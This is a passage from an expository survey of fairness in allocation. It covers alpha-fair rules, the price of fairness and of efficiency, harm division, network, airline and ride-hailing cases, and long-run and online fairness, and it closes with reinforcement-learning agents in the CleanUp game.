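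Later evidence is less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance that the game would end and who moved first, in every combination. The results largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two games when the theory predicted a larger difference, so the theory was better at ranking games than at predicting the division in any one of them.

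Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made participants earn their disagreement payoffs, whereas most earlier experiments had assigned them. When two people divide a fixed sum of money, Nash's rule raises a person's share by half of any increase in their own disagreement payoff. Participants responded less than theory predicts. In about a quarter of cases, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so that person would have lost by accepting an equal split. Anbarci and Feltovich connect the weak response to a norm of 50–50 division. Someone who follows that norm is at least partly using an equal split as the starting point, even when the experimenter has specified a different one.

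### Dividing harms

When agents have to share a burden, zero harm is not a useful point to measure gains from, because it is the best outcome an agent could have and nobody can gain relative to it. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) examines Nash's rule in such cases, which include dividing chores and choosing a site for a landfill.

Suppose that A and B must divide the cleaning and the cooking. Cleaning lowers A's utility by 4 and B's by 1, while cooking lowers A's by 1 and B's by 4. The sensible plan is for A to cook and B to clean, so that each loses 1. Maximising the product of the losses assigns the cleaning to A and the cooking to B, so that each loses 4. Minimising the product assigns both chores to one agent, because the other agent then loses nothing and the product is zero.

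The percentage test does better, but plans with different costs can pass it. For costs, a division passes if no alternative makes the sum of the percentage changes negative. The sensible plan passes, and so does one in which A does 62.5% of the cooking and B does everything else, at costs of 0.625 and 2.5. Moving from there to the sensible plan raises A's cost by 60% and lowers B's by 60%, so the sum is zero. A third plan with the roles reversed also passes. With goods, the test and a market with equal budgets lead to a single pair of utilities. Cookson and colleagues explain that with chores, even the market can have several outcomes with different costs. The test rules out even less than the market does. If two agents dislike a single chore equally, giving all of it to one of them passes.

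Choosing another alpha and minimising the same formula over costs does not fix this either. Touati and colleagues prove that as alpha grows, this minimises the smallest cost, when a fair rule should be reducing the largest. In a study of two computer servers, they avoid the problem by defining a user's utility as one divided by the user's delay. This changes what alpha means. At α = 2 the score is minus the sum of 1/u, which is now minus the total delay, so the planner minimises total delay, as a utilitarian would. At α = 1 the planner minimises the product of the delays, and applying that rule to the chores again gives one agent all the work. Alpha favours the agents with the longest delays only when it is above 2.

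A more direct solution is to measure how much each agent saves compared with some bad outcome. For A and B, that outcome could be doing all the work, which would cost either of them 5. The sensible plan then saves each of them 4 and has the highest product of savings, 16. The plan with costs of 0.625 and 2.5 has a product of about 10.9.

The choice of starting point has larger consequences when everyone must live with the same decision. In an example from Cookson and colleagues, there are two possible decisions:

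| | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Site 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent 2's cost is zero at site 1, and the planner may also choose between the sites by lottery. Choosing site 2 for certain passes the percentage test, because moving to site 1 would raise agent 1's cost by 100% and lower agent 2's by 100%. It is the only passing choice that leaves both agents with some cost, but it gives agent 1 its best outcome and agent 2 its worst.

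Cookson and colleagues compare this with a modest standard that they call individual fair share. With two agents, each agent's expected cost must be no more than halfway from its best cost to its worst. With n agents, the limit is 1/n of the best cost plus (n − 1)/n of the worst. Picking an agent at random and choosing that agent's favourite site always meets the standard. Here the limits are 0.75 and 0.5, and site 2 exceeds the second.

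A much stronger guarantee is possible for chores, which can be divided so that each agent bears at most 1/n of its disutility from doing them all. Shared decisions don't allow this guarantee. If three agents each have a different favourite among three sites, with a disutility of 0 from their favourite and 1 from either of the others, any lottery over the sites gives at least one agent an expected disutility of two-thirds or more.

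To find fairer outcomes, Cookson and colleagues propose Flipped-MNW, a rule that converts harms into benefits and maximises the Nash product. Suppose each agent's benefit is how much it saves compared with its own worst outcome. If the planner chooses site 1 with probability q, agent 1 saves 0.5(1 − q) and agent 2 saves q. The product is highest at q = 0.5, where the expected costs are 0.75 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. These costs exactly meet both limits.

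Whoever draws up the list of options can manipulate this starting point. Suppose an official adds a third site, with a cost of 1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. Nobody would choose it, but it raises agent 2's worst outcome from 1 to 3, so agent 2 now appears to save 2 units even at site 2. The product of the savings becomes 0.5(1 − q)(2 + q), which is highest when q is zero. The planner then chooses site 2 for certain, and agent 2's expected cost doubles from 0.5 to 1. A planner who measures savings from the worst outcome therefore needs an independent reason for treating that outcome as a real possibility. In their earlier work on dividing losses, from 2005, Marco Mariotti and Antonio Villar take the reference point as fixed in advance, which prevents this manipulation but leaves the planner to justify the point.

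## How much total utility is lost as alpha rises

Two measures put numbers on the trade-off between total utility and the position of the worst-off agent. Bertsimas and colleagues introduced the first, the price of fairness, in 2011, and added the price of efficiency in their 2012 paper. The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that a planner loses by using a fair rule:

(largest total − total under the rule) / largest total

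The price of efficiency is the share of the highest possible minimum utility that the planner loses by using a rule other than max-min:

(highest minimum − minimum under the rule) / highest minimum

For A and B, the largest total is 4 and the highest minimum is 0.8.

| Alpha | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 75% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
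| Infinity | 60% | 0 |

The two prices are equal at α = 1 however productive A is. If A made r units of utility per unit of resource and B made 1, both prices would be (r − 1)/(2r). The price of fairness therefore depends on the units of utility. If the planner measured A's utility in units half as large, A's productivity would be 8 instead of 4, and the price at α = 1 would rise from 37.5% to about 44%, although proportional fairness would still split the resource in half. Someone who thinks that the agents' utilities can't be compared has no reason to regard either figure as a real loss.

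Bertsimas and colleagues measure fairness by the minimum utility because they wanted a measure that always ranks the max-min allocation first among efficient divisions. Many familiar measures of inequality don't do this. Suppose three agents can receive utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) or (0.45, 0.55, 0.72). Max-min selects the first, but the standard deviation, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index all rate the second as more equal.

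### One long connection and two short ones

A shorter version of the earlier four-link network shows how the loss builds up. It has only two links, each with a capacity of 1, so a short connection's rate is 2^(1/α) times the long one's. The long connection gets

1 / (1 + 2^(1/α))

and each short connection gets the rest.

| Alpha | Long connection | Each short connection | Total | Price of fairness |
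|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 21% |
| Infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |

Each unit of rate given to the long connection takes one unit from each of the two short connections, so the total is always 2 minus the long connection's rate. Even max-min fairness loses only a quarter of the largest possible total. If the long connection crossed k links, the largest total would be k and the max-min total would be (k + 1)/2, so the loss would stay below half but approach it as k grew. The loss can exceed half only if several long connections compete with the short ones.

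### The largest possible loss

Bertsimas and colleagues prove a limit on the price of fairness that holds for any problem with a closed, bounded and convex feasible set, as long as every agent has the same largest possible utility. With n agents and a positive alpha, the price is at most

1 − min [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x]

where the minimum is over all values of x from 1 to n.

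The formula is easier to understand with a longer version of the network above. This one has x links in a row, each with its own short connection, and n − x long connections that cross every link. An allocation that ignores fairness gives all the capacity to the short connections, for a total of x. Under the alpha-fair rule, a short connection's rate is x^(1/α) times a long one's, so each long connection gets 1/(x^(1/α) + n − x). Adding up the rates and dividing by x gives the fraction in the formula. The limit is therefore the loss in the worst network of this kind, except that x may not be a whole number.

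With four agents and α = 1, the loss is largest when x = 2. Two short connections then get 0.5 each and two long ones get 0.25 each, so total utility is 1.5 instead of the maximum of 2. This 25% loss is the largest that proportional fairness can cause for four agents with equal maximum utilities.

We can use Mo and Walrand's test to show that no other problem can be much worse. Every feasible division must pass the test against the alpha-fair one, so the feasible set lies on or below a flat frontier that touches it at the alpha-fair division. If we add every division on or below that frontier that respects the agents' maxima, the alpha-fair division stays the same and the largest total cannot fall. So to find the worst case, we only need to consider flat frontiers like the one between A and B, with a cap on each agent's utility.

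As the number of agents grows, the limit behaves like

1 − Θ(n^(−α/(α+1)))

where Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". At α = 1 the share of the total that the planner is sure to keep is (2√n − 1)/n. The possible loss is thus 25% with four agents, 64% with 25 agents and 81% with a hundred. At α = 0.5 the share kept shrinks more slowly, like one over the cube root of n. Under max-min it shrinks like 1/n.

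For two agents at α = 1, the fraction in the formula simplifies to x/2 + 1/x − 1/2. Its minimum is 0.914, at x = √2, so the price of fairness is at most 8.6%. But no network has √2 short connections, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, by Yifeng Cao, Yichuan Ding and Daniel Granot, proves that the true maximum is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%.

The loss reaches 6.7% when one agent makes 1.37 units of utility per unit of resource but can use only 0.73 of the resource, while the other makes 1 and can use it all. Each agent's maximum utility is then 1. To maximise the total, the planner gives the first agent all it can use and the second the remaining 0.27, for a total of 1.27. Proportional fairness splits the resource in half, giving utilities of 0.68 and 0.5, or 1.18 in total. Cao and colleagues also find that the older limit is exact at α = 1 whenever n is a perfect square, because the worst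 x is then a whole number.

The price of efficiency has a similar limit under the same assumptions:

1 − min [(n − 1)x + x^(1−α)] / [n − 1 + x^(1−α)] = 1 − Θ(n^(−1/α))

In the worst case, n − 1 agents need little of the resource and reach their maximum utility of 1, while the last agent needs much more and gets only x. The minimum is taken over values of x for which the last agent's maximum utility is also 1. In an example with four agents, three each make 4 units of utility per unit of resource but can use only a quarter of the resource, while the fourth makes 1 unit and can use all of it. At α = 1, each agent gets a quarter of the resource, so the first three have a utility of 1 and the fourth has 0.25. Max-min would give all four 0.57, so the fourth gets 56% less at α = 1 than under max-min.

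This division has the largest possible total, so the price of fairness here is zero. The worst cases for the two prices occur in different problems, so a planner won't necessarily face both at once.

### Why unequal maximum utilities cost more

A and B, whose maximum utilities are 4 and 1, lose 37.5% of total utility at α = 1, whereas two agents with equal maxima lose at most 6.7%. When the maxima are equal, a very productive agent soon reaches its maximum and leaves most of the resource for others. A does not reach its maximum early, so a planner who maximises the total gives A everything, and any share given to B would produce much more utility if A had it.

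Suppose A still makes 4 units per unit of resource but can use only a quarter of it, so its maximum is also 1. The largest total is then 1.75, at (1, 0.75). Proportional fairness would give A more of the resource if A could use it, so it produces the same division and loses nothing. The same is true for every alpha up to about 4.8. Even max-min, which gives both agents 0.8, loses only about 9% of the largest total.

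Bertsimas and colleagues extend their limit to unequal maxima. If R is the ratio of the highest maximum to the lowest, the price of fairness is at most

1 − min [R^(1/α) x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [R^(1/α) x^(1+1/α) + R(n − x)x]

For two agents and R = 4, the limits are 15% at α = 0.5, 37.5% at α = 1 and 50% at α = 2. A and B lose exactly these amounts, so no other pair of agents with maxima in the ratio 4 to 1 can lose more at these values of α. Under max-min the limit is 60.5%, slightly above the 60% that A and B lose, because the worst x is 1.125 instead of 1.

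The loss grows as the agents' maximum utilities become more unequal, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that it is highest when one agent has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones. When α = 1, proportional fairness gives each of n agents at least 1/n of its own maximum, so the total is at least 1/n of the sum of the maxima. No division can exceed that sum, so the loss is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten agents. If the ten agents have equal maxima, the loss is at most 47%.

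Normalising the utilities would lower these figures, but at α = 1 A would give up exactly as much as before.

### Choosing alpha from the two prices

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest two ways to use these limits to choose alpha. The first is to set a tolerance. The planner can decide how much of the total it is willing to lose and pick the highest alpha that keeps the loss within that amount, or decide how far the worst-off agent may fall below its max-min level and pick the lowest alpha that guarantees this. The second is to choose the alpha at which the worst-case proportional loss in total utility equals the worst-case proportional shortfall for the worst-off agent.

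For four agents with equal maxima, the limits are as follows:

| Alpha | Highest price of fairness | Highest price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| Infinity | 36% | 0 |

The two prices are nearly equal at α = 2, which Bertsimas and colleagues recommend for balancing them. If the worst-off agent may lose at most 20%, they suggest an α of about 3. If the total may fall by at most 20%, they suggest about 1, but their formula gives a 25% loss at α = 1 and a 20% loss at about 0.6. In their later case study, they use about 0.5 for the same tolerance.

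They also advise a planner with four parties to consider only values of alpha between about 0.5 and 2, or else one of the extremes. Above 2, the possible loss in total utility hardly rises, so the planner might as well adopt max-min. Below 0.5, the worst-off agent gets so little protection that the planner might as well maximise total utility.

With this approach, the planner needs to know very little about the problem and can fix alpha once for many decisions. If the planner chose alpha from past cases instead, the parties could argue about which cases to use, since each would favour those that suited it. However, the worst case may be much worse than anything that happens in practice, and balancing the two worst cases is somewhat artificial when they come from different problems.

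A planner who knows the frontier can calculate the actual losses. For A and B, keeping 80% of the largest total requires an alpha of at most 0.58, which leaves B with 0.27. Keeping B at 80% of its max-min level requires an alpha of at least 1.71, which reduces the total by 48%. No alpha meets both targets, so the planner must decide which one to relax.

### Sharing the delays of four airlines

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their approach on air traffic. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reallocate take-off and landing slots. Its existing method assigns them in the order of the original schedule, which airlines regard as fair. Optimisation models could cut total delay by close to 10%, but by 2012 the agency hadn't adopted any of them. One of the main reasons was that nobody had settled how the airlines would share the savings.

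The study covers four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day, with historical data from two days of severe weather. An airline's utility is the number of minutes of delay it saves compared with the existing method, and a minute of delay in the air counts as 1.5 minutes on the ground. In one version the planner counts the delay of each flight. In the other, the planner multiplies it by the number of passengers on board. The results for 13 May 2005 were:

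| Alpha | Flight minutes saved, total | Flight minutes saved, worst-off airline | Passenger minutes saved, total (thousands) | Passenger minutes saved, worst-off airline (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,230 | 0 | 575.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4,020 | 802.5 | 494.1 | 51.6 |
| 1 | 3,952.5 | 892.5 | 445 | 75.9 |
| 2 | 3,907.5 | 930 | 421.4 | 88 |
| Infinity | 3,870 | 967.5 | 397.8 | 99.5 |

With flight delays, fairness reduced the total savings only slightly. The plan with the largest total (α = 0) saved 4,230 minutes of delay, with 2,250 going to one airline and none to another. Proportional fairness reduced the total by 6.6% and saved the worst-off airline 892.5 minutes. Max-min saved every airline 967.5 minutes and reduced the total by 8.5%, much less than the limit of 36%. On the other day, 27 July 2006, two airlines saved nothing at α = 0, and max-min reduced the total by only 5.6%.

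When delays were weighted by the number of passengers, the losses were much larger: 23% for proportional fairness and 31% for max-min. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so their largest possible savings were about 1.6 times as high. The plan with the largest total gave these two airlines all the savings. Moving a minute of savings from a fuller plane to an emptier one reduced the total, unlike when every flight counted equally. When the largest possible savings differ by a factor of 1.6, the loss can be at most about 37% for proportional fairness and 53% for max-min, so the actual losses were more than half of these limits.

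The balancing method did well on flight delays. At α = 2, the price of fairness was 7.6% and the price of efficiency was 3.9%. A planner who had known that day's figures in advance might instead have chosen α = 1, where the prices were 6.6% and 7.8% and so closer to equal. Relying on the worst case therefore gave up about one more percentage point of total utility.

The tolerance method gave a lower α than necessary. A planner willing to lose 20% of total utility would have used α = 0.5 and lost only 5%, although even max-min fairness would have kept the loss well below 20%. With passenger delays, the loss at α = 0.5 was 14%, so the low α was more reasonable.

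The flight figures are also evidence against rounding a low alpha down to zero. Moving from α = 0 to α = 0.5 reduced the total by 5% and raised the worst-off airline from nothing to 83% of its max-min level. The advice to round is better supported for high values of alpha, since moving from α = 2 to max-min lowered the total by less than 1% of its largest value.

These results depend on measuring savings relative to the existing method. Max-min saved 967.5 minutes each for an airline with 7,182 minutes of delay and one with 15,239, which cut the first airline's delay by 13% and the second's by 6%. An airline that thought the existing method had treated it badly would not regard equal savings as fair.

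### When a higher alpha raises the total

The total falls as alpha rises in all these examples, and researchers had conjectured that it always would. Tang, Wang and Low published the first counter-example in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* (2006). Wang's *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (2005) gives the details.

The network has five links in a row. Links 1 and 2 have a capacity of 10, and links 3, 4 and 5 have a capacity of 1,000. Each link carries one short connection. There are also two long connections: P crosses links 1 and 2, and Q crosses links 2, 3, 4 and 5. A unit of rate for P takes a unit from two short connections, a net loss of 1. A unit for Q takes a unit from four, a net loss of 3. The total is therefore

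3,020 − P − 3Q

where P and Q stand for the rates of the two long connections.

| Alpha | P | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,020 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 3,006.3 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 3.45 | 3,006.5 |
| Infinity | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3,006.7 |

The total is lowest near α = 0.95 and then rises. Q crosses more links than P, but three of Q's links have plenty of capacity. P crosses both of the crowded links, so it has the lower rate at α = 1, and a higher α helps P instead of Q.

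Suppose P gains one unit. The short connection on link 1 loses one unit. On link 2, Q and the short connection have almost the same rate, so each loses about half a unit. Q's loss frees half a unit on each of the three large links, where the short connections gain 1.5 units in total. The network gains 2.5 units and loses 2. If Q crossed only two large links, the gains and losses would cancel.

Wang derives the exact condition for any network, as long as the same links stay full. It is easiest to state when every link has a short connection. Let β_i be the net loss from giving a unit to long connection i, which is the number of links it crosses minus one. Let x_i be its rate and s_l the rate of the short connection on link l. The direct effect of a higher alpha on connection i is

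μ_i = Σ s_l^(−α) log s_l − x_i^(−α) log x_i

where the sum is over the links on its route. The long connections also affect one another through the links they share. A matrix A records this. Its entry for connections i and j is α Σ s_l^(−α−1) over the links that both use, with α x_i^(−α−1) added when i and j are the same connection. As alpha rises, the rates of the long connections change at the rate A⁻¹μ, so the total doesn't rise if and only if

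β · A⁻¹μ ≥ 0

At α = 1 in the example, P rises at a rate of 1.15 per unit of alpha and Q falls at a rate of 0.43. Weighting these rates by the net losses of 1 and 3 gives 1.15 − 1.29 = −0.14, so total utility is rising.

The condition also explains why simpler networks behave as people expected. When a network has only one long connection, as in the line network with two short connections, β and μ cannot be negative and A is a positive number, so the total cannot rise as alpha rises. Wang proves the same for networks with two long connections that cross the same number of links.

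The rule at α = 0 maximises the total by definition, so no fair rule can exceed its total, which is 3,020 in this network. The counter-example compares only positive values of alpha. Tang, Wang and Low show that, for any positive starting value, some network has a total that keeps rising as alpha increases further, but the total must first have fallen from its maximum. In this network, it recovers by less than 0.4 out of more than 3,000. Wang gives a loose upper limit of 5 units for the recovery here and leaves open whether it can be large in other networks.

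The same research found that extra capacity can reduce the total under a fair rule. In one of Wang's examples, three small links have a capacity of 2 and seven large links have a capacity of 10. Each link has a short connection, and each of three long connections crosses one small link and all seven large ones. Under max-min, the long connections get 1 each and the total is 55. If every link gains 2 units of capacity, the long connections get 2 each. Together they then use 3 more units of each large link, which gained only 2, so the short connection on each large link loses 1 and the total falls to 54. The largest possible total rises from 76 to 96, so the price of fairness rises from 28% to 44%.

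### Many agents with random utilities

The worst-case bounds get worse as the number of agents grows, but the typical loss may shrink. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) study indivisible goods, with each agent's utility for each good drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that the price of max-min fairness tends to zero in two situations.

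In the first setting, the number of agents grows and the number of goods per agent stays fixed. Suppose there is one good per agent, and draw a line between an agent and a good whenever the good is worth at least t to that agent. Every agent can have at least t exactly when the planner can match all the agents to different goods along these lines. With n agents and randomly placed lines, this is almost always possible once the chance of each line is slightly above (log n)/n. Below that point, matching fails mainly because some agent or good has no lines. So t can be very high, because each agent needs to value only about log n of the n goods that much on average.

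With a hundred agents and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the predicted minimum is about 0.95. Nobody can have more than 1, so max-min can lower the total by at most about 5%. The result also holds for many distributions with no upper limit where extremely high values are rare enough, such as the exponential. It doesn't cover heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, where a few enormous utilities can make up much of the total.

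Convergence can be slow as the number of agents grows. For exponential utilities with an average of 1 and a hundred agents, the predicted minimum utility is about 3.1, while an agent's best good is worth about 5.2 on average. The argument therefore guarantees only about 59% of the largest total, rising to about 78% with a million agents. The real loss may be smaller, since most agents get more than the minimum.

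In the second situation, the number of agents is fixed and the number of goods grows. The distribution of utilities needs only a finite mean and variance. The planner can maximise total utility by giving each good to the agent who values it most. Since all the utilities come from the same distribution, each agent is equally likely to receive any good, and over many goods their totals even out. The utilitarian allocation is therefore also almost max-min.

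Both results require that no agent is consistently better than the others at turning goods into utility. That might hold in a radio network where each user has a good signal on different channels, but it doesn't hold for A and B. If A valued every good at four times what B did, the goods would be the single resource cut into pieces, and max-min would still lose close to 60% of the total utility, however many goods there were.

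## Whether to be fair in each decision or over the long run

So far A has always been the more productive agent. Suppose instead that the advantage alternates over two rounds, with one unit of the resource to share in each. In round one, A makes 4 units of utility per unit of resource and B makes 1. In round two, these rates are reversed.

A planner who applies α = 1 to each round splits the resource equally in both rounds. Each agent gets 2 in its good round and 0.5 in its bad one, for a total of 2.5. A planner who applies α = 1 to the two-round totals gives A the whole resource in round one and B the whole resource in round two, so each ends up with 4.

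| Alpha | Each agent's total, rule applied to each round | Each agent's total, rule applied to the totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Infinity | 1.6 | 4 |

Alpha makes no difference when the planner judges fairness by each agent's total over all rounds, because the plan with the largest total utility is also perfectly equal. If the planner judges each round separately, max-min leaves both agents with 60% less than they could have had.

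The longer period helps only if the agents' circumstances change. If A made 4 and B made 1 in both rounds, α = 1 would give them totals of (4, 1) whether it was applied to each round or to both together. Alpha matters again if one agent has more good rounds than the other. Suppose A is the productive agent in three rounds out of four. Applied to totals, every alpha up to about 1.26 gives each agent the rounds in which it is productive, for totals of (12, 4), while max-min gives each agent 5.6. Applied round by round, α = 1 gives totals of (6.5, 3.5) and max-min gives each agent 3.2. Under either rule, both agents do better when the planner counts all four rounds together.

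### Scheduling vehicles over many rounds

*Throughput-Fairness Tradeoffs in Mobility Platforms* (Balasingam, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar effect in delivery and ride-hailing services, where vehicles carry out tasks for several customers. Being fair over a short period means that vehicles complete fewer tasks, because they lose time travelling between customers. In one example, two vehicles have six minutes to serve two customers, and customer 2's tasks are more spread out.

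| Schedule | Tasks for customer 1 | Tasks for customer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 28 | 13 | 41 |
| Alternating between customers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One vehicle per customer | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Mobius | 21 | 19 | 40 |

Balasingam and colleagues built a scheduling system called Mobius. In each round, it considers only schedules that maximise some weighted sum of the customers' completed tasks, which excludes those that achieve equality through a lot of extra driving. From these, it picks the schedule that makes the customers' throughput over all rounds so far most alpha-fair, so a customer who does badly in one round gets more priority in the next. If the same tasks recur in every round, the gap between the running average and the ideal division shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

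To test Mobius, Balasingam and colleagues replayed 16,817 Lyft ride requests from 40 zones of Manhattan over 13 hours, with 200 vehicles. With α = 100, which is close to max-min, Mobius gave the zones roughly equal numbers of rides and completed about 10% fewer rides than the schedule that maximized total rides. Assigning five vehicles to each zone led to 40% fewer rides than that schedule. In one quiet zone, Mobius completed two-thirds more rides than the maximizing schedule, and the average wait rose from 15 minutes to 17.

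### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The same issue arises within a single round when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose that a fair coin decides which agent makes 4 units of utility from the whole resource and which makes 1, and that the planner sees the result before dividing the resource. If the planner gives everything to the productive agent, each agent has an expected utility of 2, but one of them always ends up with nothing. If the planner splits the resource in half, both agents get something, but each agent's expected utility is only 1.25.

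With α = 1, the better plan depends on whether the planner averages before or after applying the formula. Using Atkinson's equivalent, which at α = 1 is the geometric mean, the scores are:

| Plan | Equivalent of the expected utilities | Expected equivalent of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the productive agent | 2 | 0 |
| Equal split | 1.25 | 1 |

Alpha-fairness can be applied to each person's expected utility, or applied to the utilities from each outcome and then averaged. *Fair Prophets* calls these the ex-ante and ex-post versions. They coincide at α = 0, where welfare is the sum of utilities, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Diamond objected to Harsanyi that tossing a coin for an indivisible good is better than giving it to one person outright. His objection is about expected utilities, since one person ends up with nothing either way.

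The difference can arise even when the planner knows everything about the agents. In an example from the paper, two agents would get 1 and 2 units of utility from the whole resource. Max-min gives two-thirds of it to the first and one-third to the second, so each has a utility of 2/3. If the resource is indivisible, the planner can use the same fractions as probabilities in a lottery. Each agent's expected utility is again 2/3, which is the best result by the ex-ante standard. By the ex-post standard, the lottery has a value of zero, because whoever loses gets no utility.

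Repetition brings the two standards closer together. If the agents toss the coin 100 times and the productive agent takes everything each time, each can expect a total of about 200. An agent who is productive in only 40 rounds still gets 160, compared with 110 if the planner had split the resource equally every time. A planner who will face the same agents often can therefore rely on fair chances, but one allocating a single kidney has no later rounds to make up for an unequal outcome.

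### Agents who arrive one at a time

The main results of *Fair Prophets* concern agents who arrive one at a time. The planner has one unit of the resource and knows the distribution of each agent's productivity, but learns the actual productivity only when the agent arrives. It must then decide immediately and permanently how much to give that agent. The benchmark is a "prophet" who knows every agent's productivity in advance. The competitive ratio is the share of the prophet's welfare that the planner achieves in the worst case, with welfare measured by Atkinson's equivalent.

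| Alpha | Fairness in expected utilities | Expected fairness of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | At least 0.193 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n, for n agents |

For expected utilities, an example shows why the planner cannot be sure of more than half. The first agent always gets 1 unit of utility per unit of resource. The second gets 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The prophet gives the resource to the second agent when that agent is lucky and to the first agent otherwise, for expected utilities of (0.99, 1). The planner must choose the first agent's share, a, before knowing whether the second agent will be lucky. The expected utilities are then (a, 1 − a), so the fairest plan gives each agent 0.5.

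The planner can always reach half because, by an older result, it can get at least half of the prophet's weighted total whatever weights the agents have. Suppose the prophet could reach some combination of expected utilities but the planner could not reach half of it. The planner's feasible set is convex, so a straight line would separate it from the halved point. The line's slope would give weights for which the planner gets less than half of the prophet's weighted total, which contradicts the older result. The planner can therefore reach half of any combination the prophet can reach, and halving all the utilities halves Atkinson's equivalent at every alpha.

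For outcomes, the perfect ratio at α = 1 is not very impressive, because knowing the future is no advantage there. An equal split is best at α = 1 whatever the agents' productivities, so the prophet would also split the resource equally. In the coin example, the equal split gives each agent 1.25 instead of 2.

Above α = 1, the planner needs to know which agent will be hardest to serve. If the second agent in the example makes 0.01 when unlucky instead of nothing, the prophet under max-min gives about 99% of the resource to whichever agent turns out to be less productive, and the lowest utility averages 0.0197. The planner has to guess, and any share for the first agent between about 1% and 99% gives an average of about 0.01, roughly half of the prophet's. With n agents the guarantee can fall to 1/n, which an equal split achieves without any information.

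These ratios assume that the planner knows the distributions, but it may have only past samples. In that case, for expected utilities and any alpha above 0 and up to 1, a number of samples per agent proportional to n log n is enough for a guarantee that does not shrink as n grows. The proved guarantee is below 0.2%, however. When alpha is above 1, no finite number of samples guarantees more than 1/n. The difficult cases have one agent who always makes 1 and others who very occasionally make an enormous amount. The samples will probably miss these rare events, so all the agents look alike and the planner can't tell which one needs nearly all of the resource.

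### Weighting each agent by what it already has

A planner who is fair in each round can solve the rounds one at a time, because the score is a sum over rounds. A planner who is fair over the long run maximises

Σ f(u_i1 + u_i2 + ...)

where f is the alpha-fair function and u_it is agent i's utility in round t. This does not split into separate rounds. A unit of utility for B in round two counts for more if B got nothing in round one, so the best choice depends on the agents' past utilities as well as the current circumstances. With ten agents and a hundred possible totals for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations of past utilities to plan for.

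The usual remedy uses the slope of the score. If agent i has accumulated U_i, a small gain g_i raises the score by about g_i × U_i^(−α). In each round the planner therefore chooses the division that maximises

Σ g_i / U_i^α

which is an ordinary weighted total, and then updates the weights. Since the weight is infinite for an agent with nothing, the planner starts everyone at some small positive amount.

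Suppose A always makes 4 from the resource and B always makes 1, both totals start at 1, and α = 1. In the first round, A's claim is 4/1 and B's is 1/1, so A gets the whole resource and the totals become (5, 1). A's claim is now 4/5 and B's is still 1, so B gets the next round and the totals become (5, 2). The agents keep taking turns, and the totals become (9, 2) and then (9, 3). Over time, each gets half of the resource, as proportional fairness requires. With α = 2, A gets one round in three. When productivities alternate, the same method gives each agent the rounds in which it is most productive.

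Mobius uses a related method. It compares the scores that the cumulative throughputs would have after each candidate schedule, instead of using the slope. Comparing scores is more accurate when a single round can change the totals a lot.

Neither method accounts for future rounds, so both work best when similar circumstances recur. Suppose that A can make 4 in each of two rounds, while B can make 1 in the first and nothing in the second. The weighting method gives A the first round and relies on later rounds to compensate B, which is impossible here, so the totals are (8, 0). A planner who knew about both rounds in advance would choose the proportionally fair plan, which gives B all of round one and A all of round two, for totals of (4, 1).

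### Learning agents

Two papers from 2026 apply long-run fairness to AI agents that learn by trial and error. Both use CleanUp, a game in which agents collect apples that stop growing when a river becomes too polluted. An agent earns nothing for cleaning the river, but doing so helps everyone.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained groups of seven agents, each with its own neural networks, in episodes of 100 steps. They trained a utilitarian group to maximise its total expected reward (α = 0) and a proportionally fair group to maximise the sum of the logarithms of its members' expected rewards (α = 1). By the end of training, the fair group collected about 120 apples per episode and the utilitarian group about 40. All seven agents in the fair group collected similar numbers, but only two in the utilitarian group learned to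 harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The utilitarian group's Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every agent had the same amount, was close to 0.8.

The fair group collected more apples in total, so the utilitarian agents must have failed to maximise the total, which was their objective. Xu and colleagues suggest that when every agent receives credit for everyone's apples, an agent can hardly tell which of its actions helped. The fair version reduces this noise by dividing each agent's contribution by that agent's expected reward. The experiment therefore supports α = 1 as a training method but provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces total utility. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that more recent utilitarian algorithms would make a better comparison.

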